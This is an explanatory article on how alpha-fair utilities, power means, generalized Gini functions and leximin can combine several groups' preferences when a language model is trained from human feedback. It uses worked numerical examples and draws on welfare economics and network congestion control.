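# Alpha-fairness and related welfare families for aligning AI with several groups

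## What is aggregated when one model is trained for several groups?

One of the last stages of training a language model uses people's judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments often differ between groups, whether by country, income, religion or political outlook. A developer who trains a single model for everyone therefore needs a rule that combines the groups' judgments into the one number that training maximizes. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function. Alpha-fair utilities, power means, exponential means, generalized Gini functions and leximin are all examples. They range from maximizing the sum of the groups' utilities to maximizing the utility of the worst-off group, and most have one parameter that sets how strongly they penalize inequality between groups.

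### Preference training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in its standard form. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a function r that gives every response to a prompt a score, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

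P(an annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward is chosen about 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95 percent. To fit the reward function r, the developer minimizes the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) over the comparisons in the data. This loss grows when r scores a rejected response above a chosen one.

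In the last step the developer trains the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy, because for each prompt it assigns probabilities to possible responses. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π_ref, normally the same model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), so a small β magnifies small differences in reward. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 raises one response's odds against another by a factor of about 2.7; with β = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that a seemingly minor mistake in combining people's judgments can become a large one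 in the finished model.

Developers typically run this step with the algorithms PPO or GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons (*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, 2026).

### What happens when everyone's comparisons go into one pool

The loss above has no term for who made a comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the data but the reward model never receives it. They proved that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

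The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero. There, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is the Borda count. Since the predicted win rate rises with the reward, ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score, so it describes an idealized version of what developers do.

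*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. The Borda count, which adds up pairwise wins, gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people rank blue first. One can defend this outcome, since nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last, but the developer did not choose the Borda count for that reason or any other. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace split labels with the majority's label to remove noise. Responses are then ranked by the number of majority contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests, so this data cleaning changes the winner from red to blue.

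Pooling also discards the strength of preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of the feedback comes from these customers, and that omitting the grant raises each one's utility by 0.05 but lowers each low-income student's utility by 0.6. The average effect of omitting it is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.08. If each person picks the answer that suits them better, the comparisons still favour omitting the grant by four to one, and the reward model learns to omit it. The pooled objective is therefore not the sum of utilities either. It also depends on each group's share of the feedback, which reflects who happened to give it.

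*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining how total welfare changes when one source of training data gets slightly more weight. At the RLHF solution, these effects average to zero across the sources. If the weights maximized total welfare, the effect would be zero for every source.

Changing the algorithm does not help by itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), DPO has the same problem, because it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and includes no theory of whose preferences count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) states more generally that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers intended one.

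### Group utilities and three policies

A developer can instead estimate a separate group utility for each group and choose how to combine them. A group utility is a number for how well a response or a policy serves that group, usually estimated with a reward model fitted to the group's comparisons. A welfare function then turns the group utilities into one number, which training maximizes in place of the pooled reward. This requires the strong assumption that a utility of 0.5 means the same thing for every group. The example below makes this assumption and puts all utilities on a common scale from 0 to 1.

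Suppose three policies are available for a model that serves three groups.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.55 |

The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum and picks A. Maximin, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off group, picks C. Neither picks B, although B falls only 0.1 short of the best sum and 0.05 short of the best minimum. A developer who cares about both the sum and the minimum would probably want B, and needs a different welfare function to select it.

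Economists test welfare functions against a few basic conditions. One is Pareto efficiency, which requires a rule to favour any change that makes some group better off and no group worse off. This condition doesn't rank A, B and C, because every switch between them makes some group worse off. Maximin doesn't fully meet the condition, because it rates (0.9, 0.9, 0.55) no higher than C. Pooled reward models can violate it more severely. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that, when rewards are linear in fixed features of the responses, there are populations in which every annotator prefers one response to another but the fitted model scores the rejected response higher.

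Symmetry requires that the groups' names make no difference, so that (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) are equally good. It also gives a group of ten thousand people the same weight as a group of ten million. A developer who wants people to count equally has to weight the groups by size.

Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving utility from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, should never lower welfare. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the rest. The two responses have the same sum of utilities, but the even one has a higher product, known as Nash welfare (4 against 3 for two people). The sum and the product both satisfy the principle, though the sum does so only weakly, because the transfer leaves it unchanged.

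In most choices between policies, the better-off groups lose more than the worst-off group gains. When the policy changes from A to B, groups 1 and 2 lose a total of 0.4 and group 3 gains 0.3, so the ratio of loss to gain is about 1.33. From B to C, groups 1 and 2 lose another 0.3 and group 3 gains only 0.05, a ratio of 6. Maximizing the sum rules out any change with a ratio above 1, while maximin allows any ratio as long as the worst-off group gains. A rule that picks B has to accept a ratio of 1.33 and reject a ratio of 6, and the inequality-aversion parameter α is one way to set the cutoff.

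### The case for each extreme

The best reason for the sum is that it counts a benefit the same whoever receives it. Suppose someone had to choose a policy before learning which group she would belong to, with an equal chance of each. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, holds that a rational person facing such uncertainty maximizes expected utility. She would expect 0.67 from A, 0.63 from B and 0.55 from C, so she would choose A. The standard objection, which John Rawls pressed in *A Theory of Justice*, is that the sum does not directly account for how utility is spread among people. It treats a gain to one person as making up for a loss to another, as a single person might accept a bad year in exchange for two good ones, but the members of group 3 do not receive the gains that are supposed to make up for their loss. The sum also sets no minimum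 for any group, so a policy worth (1.0, 1.0, 0.05) would beat A.

The simplest argument for maximin is that anyone in group 1 or 2 who objects to C is asking group 3 to accept less than 0.55, since group 3 scores lower under both other policies. Rawls gave the idea its best-known form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position* describes his thought experiment, in which people agree on principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own traits or social position. He argued that they would allow economic inequalities only where these benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying the principle to the scores of a chatbot's users requires a further argument. Harsanyi objects that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much others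 lose. He describes two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months from the drug. Maximin requires treating the second patient, but Harsanyi thinks the drug would do "much more good" for the first. The step from B to C has the same structure, and maximin would still require it if group 3 gained 0.001 instead of 0.05. Harsanyi grants that the two rules lead to similar choices in most ordinary situations, so his objection matters only where they differ, as they do here.

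Some recent work instead compares each group's welfare with the best that group could get. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) asks that every group receive welfare comparable to what it would get from the fixed random mixture of responses that suits it best. If A, B and C were the only options, group 3 could get at most 0.55, and groups 1 and 2 at most 0.9 each. Under A, the group that fares worst by this standard gets 36 percent of its own best.

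78 percent under B and 61 percent under C, so on this measure B does best.

### Where the families came from

The one-parameter families come from the measurement of income inequality. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, recount how the economist Anthony Atkinson, building on a 1920 paper by Dalton, argued in 1970 that every measure of inequality rests on some view of social welfare. He proposed a measure that makes this view explicit through a parameter for inequality aversion. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, developed the other main branch, in which a person's weight depends on their rank from worst-off to best-off.

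Network engineers arrived at the same functions while studying how to divide the capacity of shared links among connections. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed simple rules for raising and lowering sending rates and showed that they are stable around a "proportionally fair" division. Any change from this division causes total percentage losses at least as large as the total percentage gains. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, then introduced a parameter α that gives proportional fairness at α = 1 and approaches maximin as α grows. They wanted a compromise between fairness to users and good use of the network, since a connection that crosses several links uses more capacity than one that crosses only one. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) explicitly connects the two fields by noting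 that maximizing the sum of Atkinson's functions yields Mo and Walrand's allocation.

Machine learning researchers later adopted these functions from work on networks. *Fair Resource Allocation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) applies the network resource allocation problem to a model that learns several tasks at once, and *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does the same for teams of learning agents. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies a one-parameter family of this kind to training language models on human preferences.

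## How do alpha-fairness and power means move from the sum to the minimum?

The family that Mo and Walrand introduced gives a list of group utilities u₁, …, uₙ the score

W_α(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

and the best policy is the one with the highest score. At α = 0 the score is the plain sum. For any α above 0, an increase from 0.2 to 0.3 adds more to the score than an increase from 0.8 to 0.9, and the difference grows with α. The logarithm fills a gap at α = 1, where the general formula would divide by zero. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−α) from every term does not change which policy wins, and the new term, (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α), approaches log u as α approaches 1.

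These scores are hard to read. At α = 2, for example, policy A from the earlier example scores −7.2 and policy B −4.9. The power mean gives the same ranking on the original scale from 0 to 1:

M_p(u) = (average of uᵢ^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 − α

At p = 0 the power mean M is the geometric mean. Multiplying the alpha-fair sum W by (1−α)/n and raising the result to the power 1/(1−α) gives M. Both steps preserve order when α is below 1 and reverse it when α is above 1. Two reversals restore the original order, so the two formulas always agree on which of two lists is better. They can disagree once a developer averages scores over many prompts, because the average of the power means is not a function of the average of the alpha-fair sums.

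The power mean is also what Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, called the equally distributed equivalent. For incomes, this is the amount that would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution if everyone received it. For utilities, it is the number e that solves n × e^(1−α)/(1−α) = W_α(u). Policy A has an average utility of 0.667, but its equivalent at α = 1 is 0.545. Someone with that degree of inequality aversion regards A as exactly as good as a utility of 0.545 for every group.

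Atkinson's inequality index is the proportional gap between M and the average, 1 − M/average. At α = 1 it is 0.18 for A, 0.01 for B and 0 for C. At α = 2 it rises to 0.38 for A. Welfare equals the average times (1 − index), so the index is a percentage deduction for inequality, and α sets its size. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that Atkinson attributed the value judgements behind the index to a hypothetical independent judge. Those judgements mattered in practice, because the ranking of countries was highly sensitive to α when he applied the index to international data.

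### The main cases

**When α = 1**, welfare is the sum of the logarithms of the groups' utilities. This equals the logarithm of their product, so this case is Nash welfare. A small change in a group's utility u changes log u by the change divided by u, so only percentage changes matter. This is why Nash welfare coincides with the proportional fairness of Kelly and colleagues. In a switch from policy B to A, groups 1 and 2 each gain 29 percent and group 3 loses 60 percent, for a total of −3 percent. In a switch from B to C, groups 1 and 2 each lose 21 percent and group 3 gains only 10 percent. Both totals are negative, so B is the proportionally fair choice of the three. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out the practical advantage that multiplying a single group's utilities by a constant leaves the best choice unchanged.

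At **α = 2**, the score is −Σ 1/u and the power mean is the harmonic mean. In a network where u is a transmission rate, 1/u is proportional to the time it takes to send a file of a given size, so α = 2 minimizes total transfer time. *A Theoretical Study of Internet Congestion Control* (Wang, 2005) matches common Internet protocols to values of α, with TCP Reno at α = 2 and the newer FAST at α = 1, although these protocols only react to congestion and contain no explicit welfare function.

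When α is 1 or more, the power mean is zero if any group's utility is zero. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users utilities of 10 and 0 with one that gives both 4. The sum favours the first policy, but the second ranks higher once α exceeds about 0.24. Raising the first user's 10 far enough could reverse this only if α is below 1. The ranking therefore depends heavily on where zero is set, and adding the same constant to every utility can change it.

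**α → ∞.** For a fixed list of utilities, it is easy to work out how fast the family approaches maximin. Write m for the lowest utility. For α above 1, the average inside the power mean is m^(1−α) times the average of (m/uᵢ)^(α−1). That last average is at most 1, and at least 1/n, because the worst-off group alone contributes 1/n. It follows that

m ≤ M ≤ m × n^(1/(α−1))

With three groups and α = 12, the power mean is at most 11 percent above the minimum. The same bound gives an α high enough to choose the same policy as maximin. If one policy's minimum is 10 percent higher than another's, the policy with the higher minimum is guaranteed to win when α is above about 12.5 for three groups, or about 25 for ten. If its minimum is only 1 percent higher, the guarantee for three groups needs an α of about 111.

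Unlike maximin itself, every finite α also ranks (0.9, 0.9, 0.55) above C.

### Marginal weights and the leaky bucket

To interpret α, it helps to ask what a small gain is worth. The derivative of u^(1−α)/(1−α) is u^(−α), so a small gain to a group at utility u counts in proportion to u^(−α). Under policy A, group 3 has 0.2 and the others have 0.9. At α = 1, a small gain for group 3 counts 4.5 times as much as an equal gain for group 1, and at α = 2 it counts about 20 times as much. Only the ratio of the two utilities matters here, so groups at 0.02 and 0.09 would give the same weights. (For the exponential mean, the difference matters instead.)

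The economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, and asked how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. For a small transfer from a group at 0.9 to a group at 0.2, the fraction that arrives has to be at least (0.2/0.9)^α. This means up to 53 percent may leak at α = 0.5, 78 percent at α = 1, and 95 percent at α = 2. With no leak, the transfer raises welfare for every α above 0, so all these functions satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, as Fan and colleagues note.

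The answer holds only for small transfers, because the groups' weights move closer together as their utilities do, making the later part of a transfer worth less than the first. In the step from B to C, groups 1 and 2 lose six times as much as group 3 gains. At B the ratio of utilities is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and 1.4^α reaches 6 at α ≈ 5.3, so a small step towards C at this rate is worthwhile from that α on. The whole step needs an α of about 12, since all three groups have the same weight at C.

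### Where the choice changes

The table gives each policy's power mean at several values of α, and the weight of a small gain at 0.2 relative to one at 0.9.

| α | Relative weight | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.550 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.611 | 0.630 | 0.550 | B |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.545 | 0.626 | 0.550 | B |
| 2 | 20 | 0.415 | 0.618 | 0.550 | B |
| 5 | 1,845 | 0.263 | 0.593 | 0.550 | B |
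| 20 | about 10¹³ | 0.212 | 0.530 | 0.550 | C |

A is best up to α ≈ 0.33, B from there to α ≈ 12, and C above that. Equal steps in α do not have equal effects, since raising α from 0 to 1 changes the best option from A to B, but B remains best from 1 to 11. A developer who tried 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 would get A once and B four times, and might wrongly conclude that α hardly matters above 1 or that C is never optimal.

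The switch points also depend on which policies are available. Without B, the choice would jump from A to C at α ≈ 0.96. If the developer can randomize between policies, and each group's utility is its average over the mixture, the jumps disappear. A is then best up to α ≈ 0.19, a mixture of A and B up to 0.86, B alone up to 5.3, and a mixture of B and C beyond that, with C alone optimal only in the limit as α → ∞.

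Mo and Walrand's definition of an α-fair allocation fits this second situation. It extends the percentage test for proportional fairness by dividing each group's gain or loss by u^α and requiring that the total not be positive for any feasible alternative. On a convex set of options, such as the rates a network can carry, an allocation passes the test exactly when it maximizes W_α. With three separate policies, the one that maximizes W_α can fail the test. At α = 0.5, B has the highest score but fails against A, because a mixture of A and B would score higher than either.

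The best option also depends on how groups are weighted. Mo and Walrand allow each user a weight, which multiplies that user's term in the sum. Suppose group 3 is 10 percent of the population, the other two are 45 percent each, and the developer weights them by size, so that people rather than groups count equally. A is then best up to α ≈ 1.95 instead of 0.33, and B from there up to about 25 instead of 12. At α = 1, the weights therefore change the best option from B to A. As α goes to infinity, the weights stop having an effect, because the maximin allocation doesn't depend on how many people are worst off.

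### Is a higher α always fairer?

People who work with these functions often describe a higher α as fairer. In *Fairness*, Lan (2019) accepts that many regard α → ∞ as fairer than α = 1, and α = 1 as fairer than α = 0, but thinks it "remains unclear what it means" to call α = 3 fairer than α = 2.

A higher α does always make the objective more averse to inequality, in the sense that once an equal policy beats an unequal one, it also beats it at every higher α. This is because the power mean of any list of unequal utilities falls as α rises, while that of a list of equal utilities stays the same. For example, C overtakes A at α = 0.96 and stays ahead at every higher α.

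*An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009) derives a family of fairness measures from five axioms, which Lan later lists as continuity, homogeneity, saturation, partition and starvation. The starvation axiom, for instance, requires an equal split between two users to be at least as fair as giving everything to one. The resulting measures are Schur-concave, so they satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle. Lan describes the family as having one parameter for how to judge the users' shares and another for how the measure grows with the total. Alpha-fairness is the special case in which the first parameter determines the second, since Σ uᵢ^(1−α) equals the total raised to the power 1−α, times the sum of the shares each raised to that power. Raising α therefore changes the treatment of both the shares and the total, and a developer cannot use it to adjust only one.

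Raising α does not always change the chosen policy in the expected direction. Take two new policies, D = (0.95, 0.5, 0.5) and E = (0.72, 0.72, 0.48). D has the higher sum and is best up to α ≈ 0.47. E is best from there to α ≈ 18, and then D is best again. At the first switch, a higher α lowers the utility of the worst-off group from 0.50 to 0.48. E gives group 2 an extra 0.22 but takes 0.02 from group 3 and 0.23 from group 1, and at moderate values of α the gain outweighs the two losses together. Choosing E is defensible, but a developer who raised α to protect the worst-off group would have lowered its utility instead. This requires at least three groups, because with two, a higher α never lowers the smaller utility or raises the sum.

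Research on networks has found a similar surprise, that the total rate can rise with α. It falls in the standard example, where one long connection crosses two links of capacity 1 and each link also carries a short connection. Wang gives the long connection's rate as 1/(2^(1/α) + 1), which rises from 1/3 at α = 1 to 1/2 as α goes to infinity, while the total falls from 1.67 to 1.5. All earlier examples in the literature had shown the same fall, which suggested that a higher α always lowers the total. Wang proved this for some simple networks, then found a counter-example with five links and seven connections, in which the total rises with α once α passes about 0.95.

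In that network, two links have a capacity of 10 and three have a capacity of 1,000. One connection crosses both small links, and another crosses one small link and all three large ones. A higher α gives more to the first connection, because it uses the most congested links, and less to the second. This frees capacity on three large links at once, so the total rises. The freed capacity goes to connections that already had far more than the others. The effect is small, at most 5 units in a total of about 3,000, and Wang did not know whether larger ones are possible. *Counter-intuitive throughput behaviors in networks under end-to-end control* concludes that maximin can yield a higher total than proportional fairness. Even with α fixed, better options for everyone can reduce the sum. In another of Wang's networks, adding 2 units of capacity to every link lowers the total under maximin from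 55 to 54.

Inequality indices need not improve steadily as α rises either. Jain's index, which is common in engineering, is the squared sum of the utilities divided by n times the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when all utilities are the same. It is 0.90 for D and 0.97 for E, so the second switch, at α ≈ 18, makes the outcome less equal by this index even though it raises the minimum. Bin Sediq (2013) proved in *Towards Efficient and Fair Radio Resource Allocation Schemes for Interference-Limited Cellular Networks* that α-fair allocations always achieve the best trade-off between the sum and Jain's index for two users. With more than two users, another allocation with the same index can have a higher sum, and the gap has no upper limit. A developer who cares about Jain's index therefore has a reason to choose a different objective. This is a weaker objection to alpha-fairness in general,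 because the index ignores how well off the groups are and gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) the same perfect value as C.

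## How do generalized Gini weights and leximin differ from power means?

Under a power mean, the weight of a small gain depends on the utility of the group that receives it. Under Weymark's generalized Gini function, it depends only on the group's place in the order from worst-off to best-off. To compute the function, one sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, multiplies them by fixed weights and adds up the results:

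G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest. Engineers call such sums ordered weighted averages, a name introduced by Yager (1988) in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*. Yager allowed weights in any order, including ones that favour the best-off. Weights that decrease from the worst-off to the best-off make the function averse to inequality.

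### Which weights give which rule

With three groups, the weights (1, 1, 1) give the sum and (1, 0, 0) give maximin. A developer who mostly wants maximin but also wants to count everyone else's gains could use (1, ε, ε) with a small ε. The resulting score equals (1−ε) times the minimum plus ε times the sum, and it ranks (0.9, 0.9, 0.55) above C. Because the second and third places still get equal weight, it also ranks (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) above (0.5, 0.7, 0.75), which has a lower sum. Leximin ranks the second list higher because it breaks ties between the worst-off groups by comparing the second worst-off. No fixed weights reproduce leximin on every possible list, but weights that fall steeply enough can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

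The ordinary Gini index corresponds to weights that fall in equal steps, which for three groups are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Welfare is then the average times (1 − Gini index), just as the power mean is the average times (1 − Atkinson's index). With these weights, A scores 0.51, B 0.59 and C 0.55.

Setting the weights to 1, δ, δ² and so on, with δ between 0 and 1, leaves a single parameter. *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality* (Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) proposes a different one-parameter family, which includes the ordinary Gini index. Weights with a constant ratio are easier to work with, but no value of δ gives the ordinary Gini index for three groups. The weights in the table are scaled to add up to 1, which keeps the scores on the original scale.

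| δ | Weight on the worst-off group | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.550 | A |
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.550 | A |
| 0.7 | 46% | 0.580 | 0.609 | 0.550 | B |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.500 | 0.586 | 0.550 | B |
| 0.3 | 72% | 0.396 | 0.556 | 0.550 | B |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.269 | 0.520 | 0.550 | C |

A is best above δ ≈ 0.82, B between 0.82 and 0.26, and C below 0.26. Groups 1 and 2 share every loss equally and have an average weight of (δ + δ²)/2, so a change that helps group 3 is worthwhile when the ratio of loss to gain is below 2/(δ + δ²). This cutoff is 1.33 at δ ≈ 0.82 and 6 at δ ≈ 0.26, which are the ratios for the steps from A to B and from B to C.

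Lowering δ, like raising α, can backfire by leaving the worst-off group with less. Of the earlier policies D = (0.95, 0.5, 0.5) and E = (0.72, 0.72, 0.48), D is best when δ is above about 0.85, E is best from there down to about 0.10, and D is best again below that. When δ falls past 0.85 and the choice switches from D to E, the worst-off group's value drops from 0.5 to 0.48.

Generalized Gini welfare is common in research on fair reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as the "canonical choice", although its method works for other concave welfare functions. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method for learning from the preferences of several teachers. It reports generalized Gini welfare as a measure of how well a compromise policy serves the teachers jointly, but does not optimize it. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*,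 used generalized Gini welfare to train a traffic-light controller for a simulated intersection with eight lanes. The average wait was 1.5 percent longer than with a standard controller, but waits were much more equal across lanes.

### Lorenz curves and kinks

Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, relates the weights to running totals. For each policy, these are the utility of the worst-off group, the total for the two worst-off groups, and the total for all three. They are 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0 for A; 0.5, 1.2 and 1.9 for B; and 0.55, 1.1 and 1.65 for C. Dividing these totals by the number of groups and plotting them gives the absolute Lorenz curve.

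If one policy's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, every symmetric rule that counts all gains and strictly satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle ranks the first policy higher. In Ogryczak's example, (3, 3, 3) ranks above (1, 3, 5) by this test, and the unequal (5, 4, 9) ranks above both. The test doesn't rank A, B and C, because in each pair one policy has the higher first total and the other has the higher last total. Ranking such policies requires a judgement about which part of the curve matters more, and the Gini weights express that judgement. With the weights 1, δ, δ², welfare is (1−δ) times the first running total, plus (δ−δ²) times the second, plus δ² times the third.

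The generalized Gini function is linear as long as the order of the groups stays the same, because their weights then stay the same too. It has a kink wherever two groups tie. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) writes it as the minimum of the weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the groups. For example, if the utilities are 3 and 1 and the weights are 2 and 1, giving the larger weight to the first group yields 7 and giving it to the second yields 5, so welfare is 5.

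A minimum of linear functions is concave, so randomizing between two policies never gives less welfare than the average of the two. It can give more if the policies have different worst-off groups. At δ = 0.5, the policies (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) each score 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, while a coin flip between them gives each group 0.6 on average and scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Randomizing between A, B and C gains nothing, however, because group 3 never does better than the other two groups, which always tie. This makes the function linear over all mixtures of the three policies, so the best choice still jumps from A to B and from B to C. Under power means, randomizing removes these jumps.

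### Rank and level

Okun's leaky bucket shows the difference between the families most clearly. With three groups at different utilities and generalized Gini weights with δ = 0.5, a small gain for the worst-off group counts four times as much as one for the best-off group. Up to 75 percent of a small transfer from the best-off to the worst-off can therefore leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile, whether the two groups are at 0.9 and 0.2 or at 0.51 and 0.49. For a power mean with α = 1, up to 78 percent can leak in the first case but only 4 percent in the second. A developer who thinks small inequalities matter little has a reason to prefer the power mean. The two approaches can also be combined. *Weighting income ranks and levels* (Berrebi and Silber, 1981) gives a general formula that has the Atkinson, Kolm and Gini indices as special cases.

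Weights based on rank change abruptly when groups swap places. If new estimates swap two groups' utilities of 0.49 and 0.51, the group that counted four times as much as the other now counts a quarter as much. Total welfare barely changes, but training can push the policy in a very different direction. Under the power mean, the relative weight moves only from 1.04 to 0.96.

The effect of δ also depends on the number of groups. At δ = 0.5, the best-off group's weight is 1/4 of the worst-off group's when there are three groups, and 1/512 when there are ten. Suppose a developer splits each of the three groups in the example into two halves with identical utilities. The switch points move to their square roots, from 0.82 to 0.91 and from 0.26 to 0.51, so at δ = 0.4 the best policy changes from B to C although nobody's utility has changed. Power means don't have this problem because duplicating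 every group leaves the average unchanged. The ordinary Gini weights also avoid it. For six groups they are 11/36, 9/36, 7/36 and so on, and each consecutive pair adds up to one of the original three weights.

Power means and Gini functions also differ in how they treat groups that a decision does not affect. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines separability as the requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on the utility level of a group that is equally well off under both. Power means satisfy separability because the unaffected group adds the same term to both alpha-fair sums. Gini functions generally do not. For example, suppose δ = 0.5 and there are two policies, F and H. Group 1 gets 0.4 under F and 0.5 under H, group 2 gets 0.9 under F and 0.6 under H, and group 3 gets the same utility under both.

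| Utility of group 3 | Welfare of F | Welfare of H | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.500 | F |
| 0.55 | 0.900 | 0.925 | H |
| 0.95 | 1.088 | 1.038 | F |

When group 3 is at 0.55, it ranks between the other two, so group 2 has a quarter of group 1's weight instead of half, and its loss of 0.3 no longer outweighs group 1's gain of 0.1. It seems odd that group 3's level should decide a choice that doesn't affect group 3. One could reply that inequality is a relation between all the groups, so a loss at the top of the order matters less than the same loss in the middle. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* calls separability more demanding than it may appear and does not treat it as mandatory. Separability matters in practice because, with a Gini function, the choice can depend on whether the developer includes a group that is indifferent between the options.

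Mandal and Gan (2023) raise a different objection in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that generalized Gini welfare violates an axiom they call independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality, which requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each group's utilities under them. Independence of irrelevant alternatives usually means that adding or removing a third option should not change the ranking of two others. Gini welfare meets that requirement because it scores each policy separately.

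The proof uses two groups and two policies, worth (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.375). Multiplying the second group's utilities by 4 gives (0.5, 2) and (0.75, 1.5), which leaves the ratio between each group's two utilities the same. With weights 1 and δ, the first policy wins before the change and loses after it if δ is below 0.5, and the reverse happens if δ is above 0.5. If δ is exactly 0.5, the policies tie both times, but multiplying by 1.2 instead of 4 breaks the tie, which also violates the axiom.

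Mandal and Gan show that maximin also fails this axiom, and that Nash welfare is the only measure that satisfies it together with Pareto efficiency, symmetry and continuity. The result therefore counts against every power mean except Nash welfare (α = 1) as much as against Gini weights. This objection is more serious if the scale of each group's utility is arbitrary. If a utility of 0.5 means the same thing for every group, then multiplying one group's utilities by 4 means that group has more at stake, and a rule may reasonably respond to that.

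### Leximin and its axioms

Maximin can rank two policies equally even when one is better for some groups and worse for none, whereas leximin picks the better one. Ogryczak describes a planner who has to place service facilities when one client lives far from every possible site. Maximin then depends only on how well the plan serves this client, so it leaves the other placement decisions open even though they affect everyone else. The same could happen with a language model if group 3 speaks a language that the model handles poorly and gets a utility of 0.1 under every policy. Maximin ranks (0.3, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) equally, so an optimizer might return either. Leximin compares the second-lowest utilities, 0.3 and 0.8, and picks the second policy.

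The best-known argument for leximin starts from axioms about fairness between two people. In 1973 Amartya Sen proposed that if one person gets less welfare than another from every level of income, the first should receive more of any fixed total income. Maximizing total welfare can give that person less, because it favours whoever gains the most welfare from extra income. Peter Hammond's 1976 equity axiom compares welfare distributions directly. Under this axiom, a change that affects only two people does not make things worse if the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses but stays ahead. This applies no matter how much larger the loss is than the gain.

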